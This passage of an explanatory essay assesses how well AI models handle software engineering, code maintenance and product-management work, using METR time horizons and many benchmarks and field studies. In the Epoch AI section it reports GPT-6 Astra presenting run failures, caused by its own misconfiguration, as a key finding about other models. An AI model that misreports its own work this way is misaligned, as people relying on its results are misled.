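The 27-hour figure applies only to tasks whose answers a computer can check. The November update also covered work that needs judgment, and the models did worse on it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of the tests.

METR's researchers scored new AI evaluations that models had designed, and considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

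Models are improving at this kind of work too. METR rates newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" for the models of a year ago. Presumably the staff still might not use a design that only just clears that bar.

Designing an evaluation is more like product management than fixing a bug. Someone has to decide what is worth measuring and for whom, and it can take months to find out whether the choice was good. Reinforcement learning works poorly here because it needs a quick score for each attempt. METR had seen a similar weakness in June, when Mythos 5 made poor choices on an open-ended research task about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise.

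It is hard to tell how fast models are closing this gap, because no automatic grader exists for such work and the experts who have to read the results may disagree about them. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish. Evidence on the newest models also tends to come from work with a clear score. METR called Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1, relying mainly on a machine-learning speed contest and information from Anthropic, but it limited that judgment to verifiable tasks.

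### How reliable the hours are

The most common objection is that METR has too few long tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the original set had very few tasks of two to four hours and that many of those were cybersecurity contests, so a laboratory could raise its model's horizon by training on such contests. One reply to the post was that many other curves also fit the data and still show exponential growth. This reply is relevant to doubts about the logistic formula, but not to the shortage of long tasks. METR addressed the shortage by adding more. The upper end of Opus 4.5's interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate in the first task set to 2.3 times in the second.

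Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the 228 tasks have no valid measured human time, so METR uses an expert's value instead. People had been timed on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, so the estimates are weakest in the range that matters most for current models.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much errors in human completion times affect METR's estimates. METR's analysis treats each time as exact. Allowing for errors made the confidence intervals for the horizons 14% wider. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two testers would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, up or down. METR also leaves out people who tried a task and failed, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. Counting those attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%.

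The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If all the human times are too long by the same factor, all the horizons are too, and the doubling time stays the same. A horizon that seems to have grown from one hour to four may really have grown from 30 minutes to two hours, but it doubled twice in both cases. The trend would be wrong only if the error differed between short and long tasks. That could happen if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best testers. Those tasks would look too short, and the real growth would be faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler could not check this and asked METR for the data.

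A doubling may also mean different things at different points on the scale. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how difficult each task is for AI from the results of 26 models, then compared difficulty with how long the task takes humans. The two rise together over most of the range, but difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. They argue that difficulty could level off again, or rise steeply, for tasks longer than the current ones. They do not dispute that the measured horizons have grown exponentially.

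### Tidy tasks and testers who are new to the code

METR's tasks are tidier than most real work. The instructions are complete, nobody else is changing the code, and success is clearly defined. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the environment changes during the task, and found that models did worse on messier tasks of the same length. But performance on the messier half had improved at a similar rate. The trend was faster on SWE-bench Verified than on METR's tasks, and METR later found exponential growth in other fields too.

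In a reply to defenders of the METR graph, the critic who wrote Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that these comparisons are not independent support, because the other benchmarks share the same faults. The critic says that many of their human times are also guesses, their tasks are also unrealistic, and laboratories train their models hard for all of them. This is a fair objection to using SWE-bench Verified as confirmation, because some of its answers have leaked and some of its tests are faulty. It is less convincing as an explanation for the whole trend, since METR keeps most of its tasks private.

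Some companies now publish figures for real work, and these are much lower. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares 80% horizons inside OpenAI and Google with extrapolations of METR's results for matching models. The extrapolations are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The company figures, calculated from other ratios in the essay, are about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. Naam also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict. The comparison includes little from Anthropic, which redacted most of the key evidence in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

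Naam's yardstick converts scores on Epoch AI's general index into hours, so it is not a METR measurement. But the gap remains when using METR's own number. If the 80% horizon is still about a fifth of the 50% horizon, 27 hours at 50% corresponds to a little over five hours at 80%, which is still 27 times OpenAI's 12 minutes.

Part of the difference may come from requests that nobody could complete. Kwa and colleagues made sure that a person had finished each of their tasks at least once, but requests in an ordinary workplace aren't screened this way. If more than one request in five is impossible or too vague to complete, a model can't reach 80% success even on very short tasks. An 80% horizon on real work therefore depends on the quality of the requests as well as the model's ability. It is still a useful warning to a manager who plans to delegate such requests without checking the results.

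Another part may come from whose times are used to measure task length. METR's testers are skilled but have never seen the code before, much like a new hire or a freelance contractor. Kwa and colleagues found that, on a small set of METR's own pull requests, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix the issues as the people who maintained the code. The models' success on these tasks was consistent with their horizons only if task length meant the contractors' time.

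At those ratios, a task that takes a newcomer 27 hours would take a maintainer between 1.5 and 5.4 hours. This conversion is rough because the sample was small and the advantage of knowing the code may shrink on longer tasks. The 27-hour figure applies to a company that would otherwise hire a contractor who doesn't know the code. At the ticket company, a developer may have worked on the payment system for years, so the model would save them far less time.

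## Architecture and maintenance: private codebases and code quality

A maintainer works faster than a newcomer partly because they know the program's architecture, meaning which part does what and what else breaks when one part changes. The architecture also largely determines how much work each later change takes.

### Two designs that pass the same tests

Suppose the ticket company adds a 5% service fee to every ticket it sells on its website, in its phone app and at its box office. In one design, the developer writes `price * 1.05` in the code for each of the three. In the other, the developer writes a single function, `add_fee`, that all three use. Both designs pass a test that buys a €40 ticket in each place and checks that each costs €42 in total.

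A year later, the company lowers the fee to 3% for charity concerts. The developer edits one place if the code uses the single function, but otherwise has to find every copy, including those that colleagues have since pasted into the code for refunds and monthly accounts. If the developer misses the copy in the refund code, a customer who paid €41.20 gets €42 back.

No number of hidden tests can detect this difference before the fee changes, because until then the two designs give the same output for every possible purchase.

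Copying the code for a fee does no harm if the fee never changes. Good architecture depends on guessing which changes will come, which is one reason it is hard to grade. When the guess is wrong, or nobody made one, the company has technical debt, meaning that the hour it saved at the start leads to extra work whenever the fee changes.

### Working in a company's private code

An agent has to understand an existing product's design before it can design anything new for it. Real-SWE tests this on code that was never public. In September 2026, Specific Labs published results for ten tasks from codebases it had licensed from companies, including one for an event app with more than 200,000 users. Eight systems, each a model in a coding tool such as Claude Code, attempted every task eight times. Claude Fable 5.1 came first, succeeding in 31 of its 80 runs (38.8%). GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 33.8%,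 and GPT-5.6 Sol came last with 16.2%.

One task involves a billing service whose invoices come out without tax. The instruction is a single paragraph, and it contains several rules:

- Some businesses on the platform set their own tax rate, some want an outside tax service to calculate it from the buyer's address, and some charge no tax.
- A customer with an exemption pays no tax, whatever the business has chosen.
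- If the tax service rejects an address, the system has to report the problem and still issue the invoice.
- Once an invoice is settled, the system has to file the sale with the tax service under the invoice's number.
- Invoices between European parties have to show both VAT registrations.

The instruction doesn't specify where any of this belongs in the code, so the agent has to find out which setting holds a business's choice, how the company records exemptions, what product category each business sells under and which event marks an invoice as settled. It also has to identify the test accounts, because the tax service has separate systems for tests and real sales.

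A plausible solution can easily get one of these wrong. If the code reports a sale when the invoice goes out instead of when the customer pays, the invoice total will be right but the tax return will be wrong. If it sends a test account's sale to the real system, it reports income that never existed.

Agents seem to have even more trouble when people hold the missing information. SWE-CoWork simulates a company where the requirements are spread over about six colleagues. The best agents pass nearly two-thirds of the tests but finish only 7 or 8 of 101 assignments (Cornelißen, 2026, *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team*).

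Real-SWE's scores are imprecise because they rest on only ten tasks, and repeated runs of one task tend to end the same way. The margin of error on Fable 5.1's score would be about 11 points either way if the 80 runs were independent, and about 30 points if all eight runs of each task always agreed. The real margin is probably somewhere between, so Fable 5.1's five-point lead over GPT-6 Astra is too small to show that it is the better model. Specific Labs sells data of this kind, so it has an interest in showing tasks that current models fail.

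An older comparison also found lower scores on private code. In Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), GPT-5 solved 23.1% of the public tasks and 14.9% of those from private companies, while Claude Opus 4.1 solved 22.7% and 17.8%. By September 2026, the best scores in Scale AI's standard setup were 61.5% and 51.5%, both from Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, according to the software vendor Morph. GPT-5's score was about a third lower on private code than on public code, and Muse Spark 1.1's was about a sixth lower. The remaining gap may come from leaked public answers, but the private tasks may also be harder.

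### Agents that extend their own code

Real-SWE gives the agent a structure that people designed, and its grader checks only behaviour. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) has agents design their own programs and then keep adding to them. Its 36 problems have three to eight stages each, 196 in total. At every stage the agent gets a new specification and its own earlier code, but not the earlier conversation. The specification describes only the program's external behaviour, so the agent has to decide on the internal structure. The agent never sees the tests.

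In one problem, the agent builds a tool for searching source code. The first stage covers only Python files, and the agent doesn't know that other languages are coming. The second stage adds JavaScript and C++, the third adds searches by the structure of the code, the fourth adds automatic fixes, and the fifth adds Go, Rust and Java. An agent that spreads Python-specific code through the whole program in the first stage has to rework it in the second and again in the fifth.

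A stage counts as solved only if the program passes all its tests and those of every earlier stage. None of the 15 models tested finished a whole problem. GPT-5.5 did best, solving 29 of the 196 stages. This scoring is harsh, since one early error can make every later stage fail. But agents also got worse on the core tests, which cover only behaviour that the specification spells out. The pass rate on these tests fell from 64.6% at the first stage to 35.5% at the last, and the cost per stage more than doubled. Later stages may simply be harder, so bad structure may not explain the whole decline.

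Orlanski and colleagues also measured the code directly. Their first measure, erosion, captures how far the program's complexity sits in a few overgrown functions. Each function gets a mass:

mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

Cyclomatic complexity is roughly one plus the number of places where the code branches. Erosion is the share of a program's total mass that is in functions with a complexity above 10. For example, a program with one function of mass 200 (100 lines, complexity 20) and ten functions of mass 8 each (16 lines, complexity 2) has an erosion of 200 / 280, or 0.71.

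The second measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 wasteful patterns. Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 expanded a program's main function from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages, because it gave each of seven options its own near-identical pair of branches.

For comparison, the team applied the same measures to 473 open-source Python projects. Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* page has since added newer models:

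| Code by | Stages solved | Stages passing core tests | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.2% | 57.7% | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| GPT-5.5 | 14.8% | 66.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 12.8% | 71.9% | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 13.3% | 72.4% | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 16.3% | 69.4% | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| Open-source projects | – | – | 0.34 | 0.19 |

The newest models write much less repetitive code, and GPT-6 Astra's verbosity is below the average for the open-source projects. Erosion has not improved similarly since GPT-5.5, and the share of solved stages has hardly changed. The three newest models ran at a very high effort setting. At medium effort, Opus 5.5's erosion was 0.70, the same as Opus 4.5's, at about a quarter of the cost.

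GPT-5.5 wrote cleaner code when given a list of bad habits to avoid. Its erosion and verbosity both fell to 0.21, which is about as tidy as the open-source projects or tidier. But it solved only 18 stages instead of 29, and its code still got worse from stage to stage.

The two measures also miss some kinds of bad design. In an earlier post on the benchmark, Orlanski found that Opus 4.6 copied code and let it sprawl, while GPT-5.3 Codex built too many layers. Neither measure directly penalises unnecessary layers, and splitting a big function into many small ones lowers erosion whether or not the split makes sense.

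### Larger changes to code that people wrote

Most maintenance happens in code that somebody else started. *SWE-EVO* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) gave agents the release notes for the next version of an established Python project and asked them to produce that version. It has 48 tasks from seven projects. The average task required the original developers to edit 21 files and 610 lines, and is checked by 874 tests. GPT-5.2 solved 22.9% of these tasks, compared with 72.8% of those in SWE-bench Verified.

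Le and colleagues give 25% as the best result, from GPT-5.4. They also report 39.6% for the Chinese model GLM-4.7, but that figure is doubtful. The same model scored 4.2% in a different harness, and 39.6% would mean it solved 19 tasks, while the team counts only about 17 as solved by any model. Tasks that no model solved combined about 15 pull requests on average, compared with fewer than two for the easiest group. The models in this study are at least one generation old, and its scores, like those of SWE-bench, don't measure code quality.

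Senior SWE-Bench is designed to score code quality as well as behaviour. Its "basic" solve rate counts solutions that pass behaviour tests, and its "tasteful" rate counts those that also avoid bloat and follow the project's conventions. In *Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion*, Ehrenberg (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 had a basic rate of 62.1% (59 of the 95 tasks that counted) and a tasteful rate of 34.7% (33 tasks).

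Good test scores don't guarantee good design. In *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026), GPT-5.5 beat Fable 5 on the basic rate, 56.8% to 46.5%, but lost on the tasteful rate, which measures quality, 15.9% to 29.1%. The quality scores depend heavily on the setup, however. Three weeks later, with a panel of two models as judges, more runs and a revised set of tasks, GPT-5.5's tasteful rate had risen to 29.5%.

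Teams reduce technical debt by refactoring, which means changing the structure of code without changing what it does. Arakelyan, Bharadwaj and colleagues built a test with 70 refactoring tasks for Scale AI. *SWE Atlas is Complete* (Siegel, 2026) reports that the top scores in May 2026 were just under 50%. Agents often left dead code behind or missed some of the places that used the code they had changed. The ticket company's developer makes the second mistake when they forget the copy of the fee in the refund code.

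### What happened in projects that adopted Cursor

In a real project, unlike in a benchmark, people can reject or repair what an agent writes. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studied 806 GitHub projects that had adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. It compared how they changed after adoption with changes over the same months in 1,380 similar projects without Cursor (a difference-in-differences design). A scanning program counted warnings about likely faults and measured how hard the code was to understand.

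| Outcome | Average change after adoption |
|---|---|
| Commits | +3% (not significant) |
| Lines added | +29% |
| Warnings | +30% |
| Code complexity | +42% |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7% (not significant) |

In the first month, projects made 55% more commits and added three to five times as many lines. This gain in speed was gone after two months, but the extra warnings and complexity remained.

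Technical debt seems to have grown too little to explain the whole loss of the speed gain. He et al. found that more complex projects slowed down later, but they estimate that complexity would have to rise about threefold, or warnings about fivefold, to cancel the gain entirely. The actual increases were far smaller. They think many developers tried Cursor, became frustrated and stopped using it. This fits their data, in which speed stayed higher in months when developers were still editing their Cursor settings.

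Much of the fall in quality came from writing more code. Among projects growing at the same pace, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings and raised complexity by only 9%. A team that adds code faster therefore needs to review and clean it up faster, even if the agent's code is no worse than the team's own.

The study by He and colleagues has no record of which models the projects used. Most projects adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025, when the best model had a time horizon of about an hour, and the data end in August 2025. The comparison group also used some AI, such as autocomplete. The study is good evidence about early agents in open-source projects, but it can't show what current models do in a company with mandatory review.

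Orlanski and colleagues looked for a similar decline in 321 of the open-source projects they studied, comparing commits from before and after January 2024. Erosion rose by 0.014 and verbosity by 0.002, less than an agent working alone adds in a single stage of the benchmark. Some of these projects may use little AI, but the small change suggests that human maintainers have so far prevented most of the decline.

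### Duplication, defects and security flaws

The evidence on code duplication differs between agents working alone and agents supervised by developers. In SlopCodeBench, where agents from Opus 4.5 to GPT-5.5 worked alone, duplicated code nearly doubled over the course of a problem. He et al. found no clear increase in projects where developers supervised the agent, although heavy users of Cursor may have had a modest one.

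A feature that worked at one stage and fails at the next is a useful sign of defects. GPT-5.5's programs passed all of a stage's new tests 28.1% of the time, but they passed both those and the tests from earlier stages only 14.8% of the time. So in about half of the stages where the new features fully worked, something older was broken. Some of those faults had been there from the start, and the agent had never fixed them. Across the 15 models, the pass rate on error-handling tests also fell, from 80.1% to 62.2%.

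Security flaws are harder to spot, because an insecure program can do everything its user wants. If the ticket company's transfer page never checks who owns a ticket, it still works for honest customers, but a thief can use it to take other people's tickets. Endor Labs' *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass* tested a current model, whose solutions passed the functional tests in 64.8% of cases and the security tests in 36.9%. Even if every secure solution also worked, about 43% of the working solutions were insecure, and the share is higher if some secure solutions didn't work.

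Fable 5.2 was 72% cheaper than Fable 5.1 on these tasks and took a median of 1.9 minutes instead of 7.2, but its solutions were no more secure. Endor Labs sells security software, so it has an incentive to find security problems. But it removed 63 solutions because the model had memorized the published fix, which should make the result more reliable.

### Whether the gap is closing

One can reasonably argue that these problems are temporary, because models are improving, other models can review their code, and rewriting a bad program now takes little effort. Models can now also prove that some programs are free of certain faults.

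The evidence on stronger models is mixed. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), early-2025 agents attempted 18 real tasks and often wrote code that worked but that nobody could use as it stood, because of poor tests, formatting or general quality. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) used 100 harder tasks, with a median solution of 471 lines, and a grader that blocks changes a maintainer would refuse. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%. These scores include partial credit, though, and on 80 of the tasks no model got full marks in all five runs.

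Progress on design itself looks slower. According to Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding Leaderboards*, the best tasteful rate on Senior SWE-Bench has risen from 34.7% in July to 39.3%, a gain of about four tasks. Opus 5.5 has the top score. Snorkel AI's *Benchmarks for what frontier AI hasn't solved* reports that Opus 5.5 also leads LibraryDesignBench, with 48.9%. This benchmark measures how well agents design code packages for other agents to use, and it is too new to show a trend.

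Automated review is promising because judging a design may be easier than producing one. Snorkel AI found that its model judges agreed with human experts well enough to grade code quality, and a team could use such judges to send bad code back before a person sees it. But this might also lead models to solve fewer problems, since GPT-5.5 wrote cleaner code but solved fewer stages when given the SlopCodeBench instructions. None of these studies tested whether repeated review by a second model keeps code quality from declining over many changes.

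Opus 4.7 copied a 16,000-line toolkit for $251, which supports the argument that technical debt stops mattering if an agent can replace a whole program for a few hundred dollars. However, that agent could compare its work with the original program at any time, and the original's behaviour was correct by definition. The ticket company has no such reference for a feature it has just invented, and its new program would still have to handle every ticket the old one had sold.

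Agents also don't seem to rewrite code from scratch when they could. SlopCodeBench set no cost limit, and an agent could start again at any stage. By the late stages, an agent's changes typically came to about 30% of the length of the code, so it was mostly patching existing code.

Proofs offer the strongest protection, but for a narrower problem. A formal proof covers every input within its stated limits, whereas a test tries only some, and a separate program checks each step of the proof. Such proofs used to take a lot of work. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. In some cases it first had to fix bugs it had found. For a library for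 RISC-V chips, the proofs show that single-threaded test programs can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

This could remove whole classes of security flaw from code that many programs share. It could also make refactoring safer, because a developer can change the structure and check that the property still holds. But a proof about behaviour, like a test, can't distinguish between the ticket company's two fee designs, since both charge the right fee. Someone also has to state the right property. A proof that the billing service never crashes would not reveal that it files sales before customers have paid.

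## Product decisions and whole jobs: tests graded by people

Someone has to decide what a billing service should do before anyone can test it or prove anything about it. This is the job of product management. At the ticket company, that means finding out what customers need, choosing what to build, writing the requirements, ranking the work, and judging whether the result helped.

### Why a computer can't easily mark this work

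Some customers who ask to transfer a ticket have fallen ill and would rather have a refund, others want a friend to go in their place, and a few want to resell at a profit. A product manager learns this by reading their messages, phoning them and watching what they do. To grade this work automatically, a program would need a list of what customers really want, which someone can only produce by doing the work first.

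Choosing what to build is hard to grade because the company sees only the outcome of what it built. If it builds transfers and sales rise by 2%, it still doesn't know how sales would have changed if it had made refunds easier instead. Ranking a list of projects repeats this problem for each one, and the projects are hard to compare. Whether a week is better spent on transfers or on fixing a slow checkout page depends on how much money the company has and what it is trying to become.

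Programs can partly check written requirements. They can detect that two rules contradict each other, but a missing rule, such as one for cancelled concerts, is much harder to detect because nothing in the document mentions it.

It may take months to find out whether the feature serves its purpose, and the usage figures can be misleading. For example, 10,000 transfers in the first month would overstate the feature's success if resellers made 8,000 of them.

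A company can test some choices on real customers, for example by showing the transfer button to half of them and comparing sales. This produces a score, but slowly. CodeMidas could score 32 attempts at a programming task automatically, but testing 32 versions of a feature on customers one at a time, for a month each, would take more than two and a half years. Testing them all at once would split customers into 32 groups, which might be too small to show a difference. Someone would also have to decide whether sales are the right thing to measure.

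Researchers therefore mostly test this kind of work by asking people to grade the results or by comparing a model's decision with one a person made.

### Choosing between proposals

An OpenAI team released SWE-Lancer, an early test of the second kind, in early 2025. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) describes it as a set of more than 1,400 tasks from the freelance marketplace Upwork that had paid over $1 million in total. In some tasks, the model writes the code. In the managerial tasks, it chooses among competing technical proposals for a job and gets the point if its choice matches the original hiring manager's.

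Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 44.9% of the managerial tasks and 26.2% of the coding tasks right. These scores don't show that the model was a better manager than programmer, because a random guess on a managerial task with four proposals is right 25% of the time, while random code almost never passes a test.

The manager's choice is also a weaker answer key than a set of tests. Two proposals may be equally good, or the manager may have picked the worse one, in which case a model that chose the better one would lose points.

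The decisions are closer to architecture than to product management, because someone had already decided the job was worth doing and the proposals were about how to do it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is also more than two years old, so its scores are mainly of historical interest.

### Finding out what the client wants

A model that gets an incomplete request has to notice what is missing and ask the right person. SWE-CoWork tests this fairly directly by splitting the requirements among simulated colleagues, and even the best agents finished few of its assignments. Real customers are harder to question than these colleagues, because a customer may not know what they want until they see it.

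Tests of paid work usually leave out discussion with the client. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed three of these tests and found that each gives the model one fixed set of instructions and grades one set of results. Nobody discusses the goals with the model, clarifies the requirements or comments on a draft. The instructions for one test, the Remote Labor Index, included "Do not ask any questions." A high score on such a test doesn't show that a model can work out what a client needs.

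### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) does test whether a model can finish a whole commission. It uses 240 projects that professionals, most of them freelancers on Upwork, had already completed. Each project includes a brief, the files needed for the work and the professional's finished result. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. The means are much higher, at 28.9 hours and $633, because some projects were very large.

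Three people compare the AI's result with the professional's, judging as a reasonable client would. The AI succeeds if most of them find that its work meets the brief as well as the professional's does and that such a client would accept it. There is no partial credit. The team first tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional. With the simpler rule, the graders agreed with one another 94.4% of the time.

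The best score has risen quickly:

| Date | Best system | Projects completed to the professional's standard |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The last figure is from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), which puts both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at about 21%. The best score rose from 6 of 240 projects to about 99 in just over a year.

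A more generous test setup probably explains some of the rise. In 2025 the standard setup stopped agents after an hour, and they used an average of $2.34 of computing per project. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that for the July results, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a budget of $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5. A second agent played a demanding client and sent the work back until it was satisfied or the budget ran out.

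But the models matter too. Brand and Burnham report that Claude Opus 4.5 scored only 4%, even though it already had a much longer time limit and more software. In July, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 also had the second agent to check their work and scored 6.3% and 8.3%.

Very little of the index is software engineering. Graders look at the results in a web browser, so Mazeika and colleagues left out desktop programs and back-end development (the parts of a system that users never see, such as the ticket company's payment records). They also excluded work that requires a team or contact with the client. The largest categories include video, 3D modelling, graphic design, games and audio. Most of the remaining software is something a client can look at, such as web apps and interactive charts.

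The 41.3% figure could be too high as an estimate of how much of its work a software team could hand over, because every brief is complete and nobody has to maintain the result. It could also be too low, because many of the projects depend on visual work that has been difficult for models, and the researchers left out content writing on the grounds that AI could already do much of it.

The July results also limit what a time horizon can be used for. On METR's software tasks, models fail more often as the time a human needs increases. On the Remote Labor Index, their success rate stayed flat or rose slightly as human time increased. Models can fail to transcribe music that a professional transcribes quickly, yet they can produce in minutes some digital art that takes a person hours. A 27-hour horizon on checkable software tasks is therefore weak evidence about whether a model can do a 27-hour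 design job.

### When models do the grading

Human grading is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an automated judge, an agent that opens both results and decides whether a client would accept the AI's. The team adjusted it until it matched human graders on four earlier systems, and then tried it on two newer models:

| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the automated judge |
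|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The judge ranked the models in nearly the right order but accepted two to three times as much of the new models' work as people did. One project asked for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to be based on was crude and had no surface textures. To notice this, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right program and look around, which agents still do poorly.

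This is a problem for teams that want a second model to approve finished work. A critic can still help find faults, because catching some bad work is easier than certifying that none is left. The center found that its demanding second agent improved the results. A judge that was accurate on last year's models may also be too lenient with this year's, whose mistakes are harder to see.

### Epoch AI tests its own jobs

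AI's scores on paid work vary widely with the type of work. In February 2026, the best score on the Remote Labor Index was about 4%, while GPT-5.2 Pro matched or beat human experts on 74% of the tasks in GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of mostly research and writing tasks from 44 occupations. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* points out that AI's economic effects were still muted. Anson Ho, a senior researcher at Epoch AI, tried to hand some of his own tasks to AI. It failed all of them, though he expected that to change before the end of the decade.

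*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a larger version of this experiment. Six models attempted 11 tasks from five areas of Epoch AI's work: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. According to Epoch AI, each model got about as much context as a new employee, with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no help.

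Staff graded the results against a rubric listing what they would expect from a colleague. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with an average of 65%. The organisation would hand over a task only if it scored 100%, and every one of these results would have been sent back for changes or rejected.

The missing 35% matters more than it may seem. Suppose a task has ten requirements and a model meets each with the same probability, independently of the others. The chance of meeting all ten is then:

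| Chance of meeting each requirement | 65% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of meeting all ten | 1% | 11% | 35% | 60% | 90% |

Real requirements are not independent, and some are much harder than others, so these numbers are only an illustration. But they show how a model could improve for a long time without finishing any tasks, then start finishing many within a short period. Epoch AI's researchers have already removed one task, a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right the first time, and the organisation now partly automates that step.

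Removing that task also made the results look somewhat worse, since the set no longer includes work that a model can already do.

The models did best on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, and worse on work that required judgment. In one task, GPT-6 Astra designed and ran a small experiment on other AI models. It set too low a limit on how much text those models could produce, so 22% of the runs gave no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A product manager at the ticket company would make the same mistake by concluding that nobody wants transfers when the transfer button is broken.

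Fable 5.1 had trouble with a different judgment, deciding what to leave out. It was given many examples of the organisation's graphics and asked to design a new one, but it included so much information that the chart was hard to read. The human designer's version was clean and simple. Deciding what to leave out is also a large part of product management, and a model can't learn it from any single example.

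Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models in a November retest, which included two newer ones, met the standard for employees. Both rounds used too few tasks, all from one research organisation, to give a reliable success rate for office work in general, and only the interactive data tools closely resemble a software product. The tests are most useful for showing the mistakes models make, because the graders knew what the work was for.

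### A model chooses a product

In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick (2026), who teaches entrepreneurship, gave Fable 5.2 a task closer to a real product decision. He asked it to start a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. The model compared 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that tells equipment sales staff which park and water projects local governments are planning, before they go out to bid. It read public agendas from 201 city and county governments to make the first issues, wrote a marketing plan, and set prices.

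Mollick would have been impressed if a team of MBA students had produced this by the end of a semester. The model estimated the chance of success at 20–40%. He stopped the experiment before the business launched, partly because he worried it would charge people for something poor. The plan therefore satisfied an expert but was never tested on customers, and we don't know whether the idea was any good.

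Another of his requests shows how a model can follow instructions and still miss the purpose. He asked for a fun, engaging website that would recreate a famously hard literature course taught by the poet W. H. Auden. The first version was accurate but joyless, with 15 weeks of material and tests. After he complained, the model made a childish game about ringing bells, and he had to correct it again. The model fixed each problem within minutes, but only after he had pointed it out.

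Mollick wasn't sure whether to blame the model, his instructions or a difference in taste. Product managers have the same trouble telling why a feature disappoints.

### Context, judgment and authority

Models may fall short at this work because they lack information, because they use it badly, or because nobody has given them the power to decide. These problems need different remedies, and better models would help with only some of them.

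Missing context is probably the main problem in SWE-CoWork, but it can't explain much of the shortfall on the Remote Labor Index, where each brief contains what the professional needed. It may explain part of the shortfall at Epoch AI, where a designer who has worked there for years has heard many more charts criticised than a new employee has. Better models could close some of this gap by asking better questions and searching a company's records more thoroughly, but they can't look up what nobody has written down. No record shows how customers will react to a feature that doesn't exist yet, for example, so a person or an agent has to find out.

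Weak judgment is the better explanation when a model has the facts and still draws the wrong conclusion, as GPT-6 Astra did with its failed runs. Better models should be able to remove much of this weakness, and models are already improving at some tasks of this type, including METR's test of designing evaluations. Progress may be slower than in coding, though, because training needs a score and automated judges can score work too highly. Other failures are problems of basic execution. In the first round of the Remote Labor Index, 17.6% of the results had corrupted files and 35.7% were incomplete. Failures included eight-second videos when the client had asked for eight minutes.

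A lack of authority can't explain the models' low scores on these tests, since they didn't need anyone's permission to do the work well. Authority matters once a model is good enough to use. The ticket company's product manager can phone a concert promoter, refuse a request from the head of sales, or spend €5,000 on a trial. They also have to answer for the decision if customers lose money. Fable 5.2 didn't have the authority to act on its own when it asked whether it could start sending public records requests to local governments, and Mollick told it to make a demonstration instead. A more capable model might earn more trust, but the company would still have to decide how much to let it do, and customers would still hold the company responsible.

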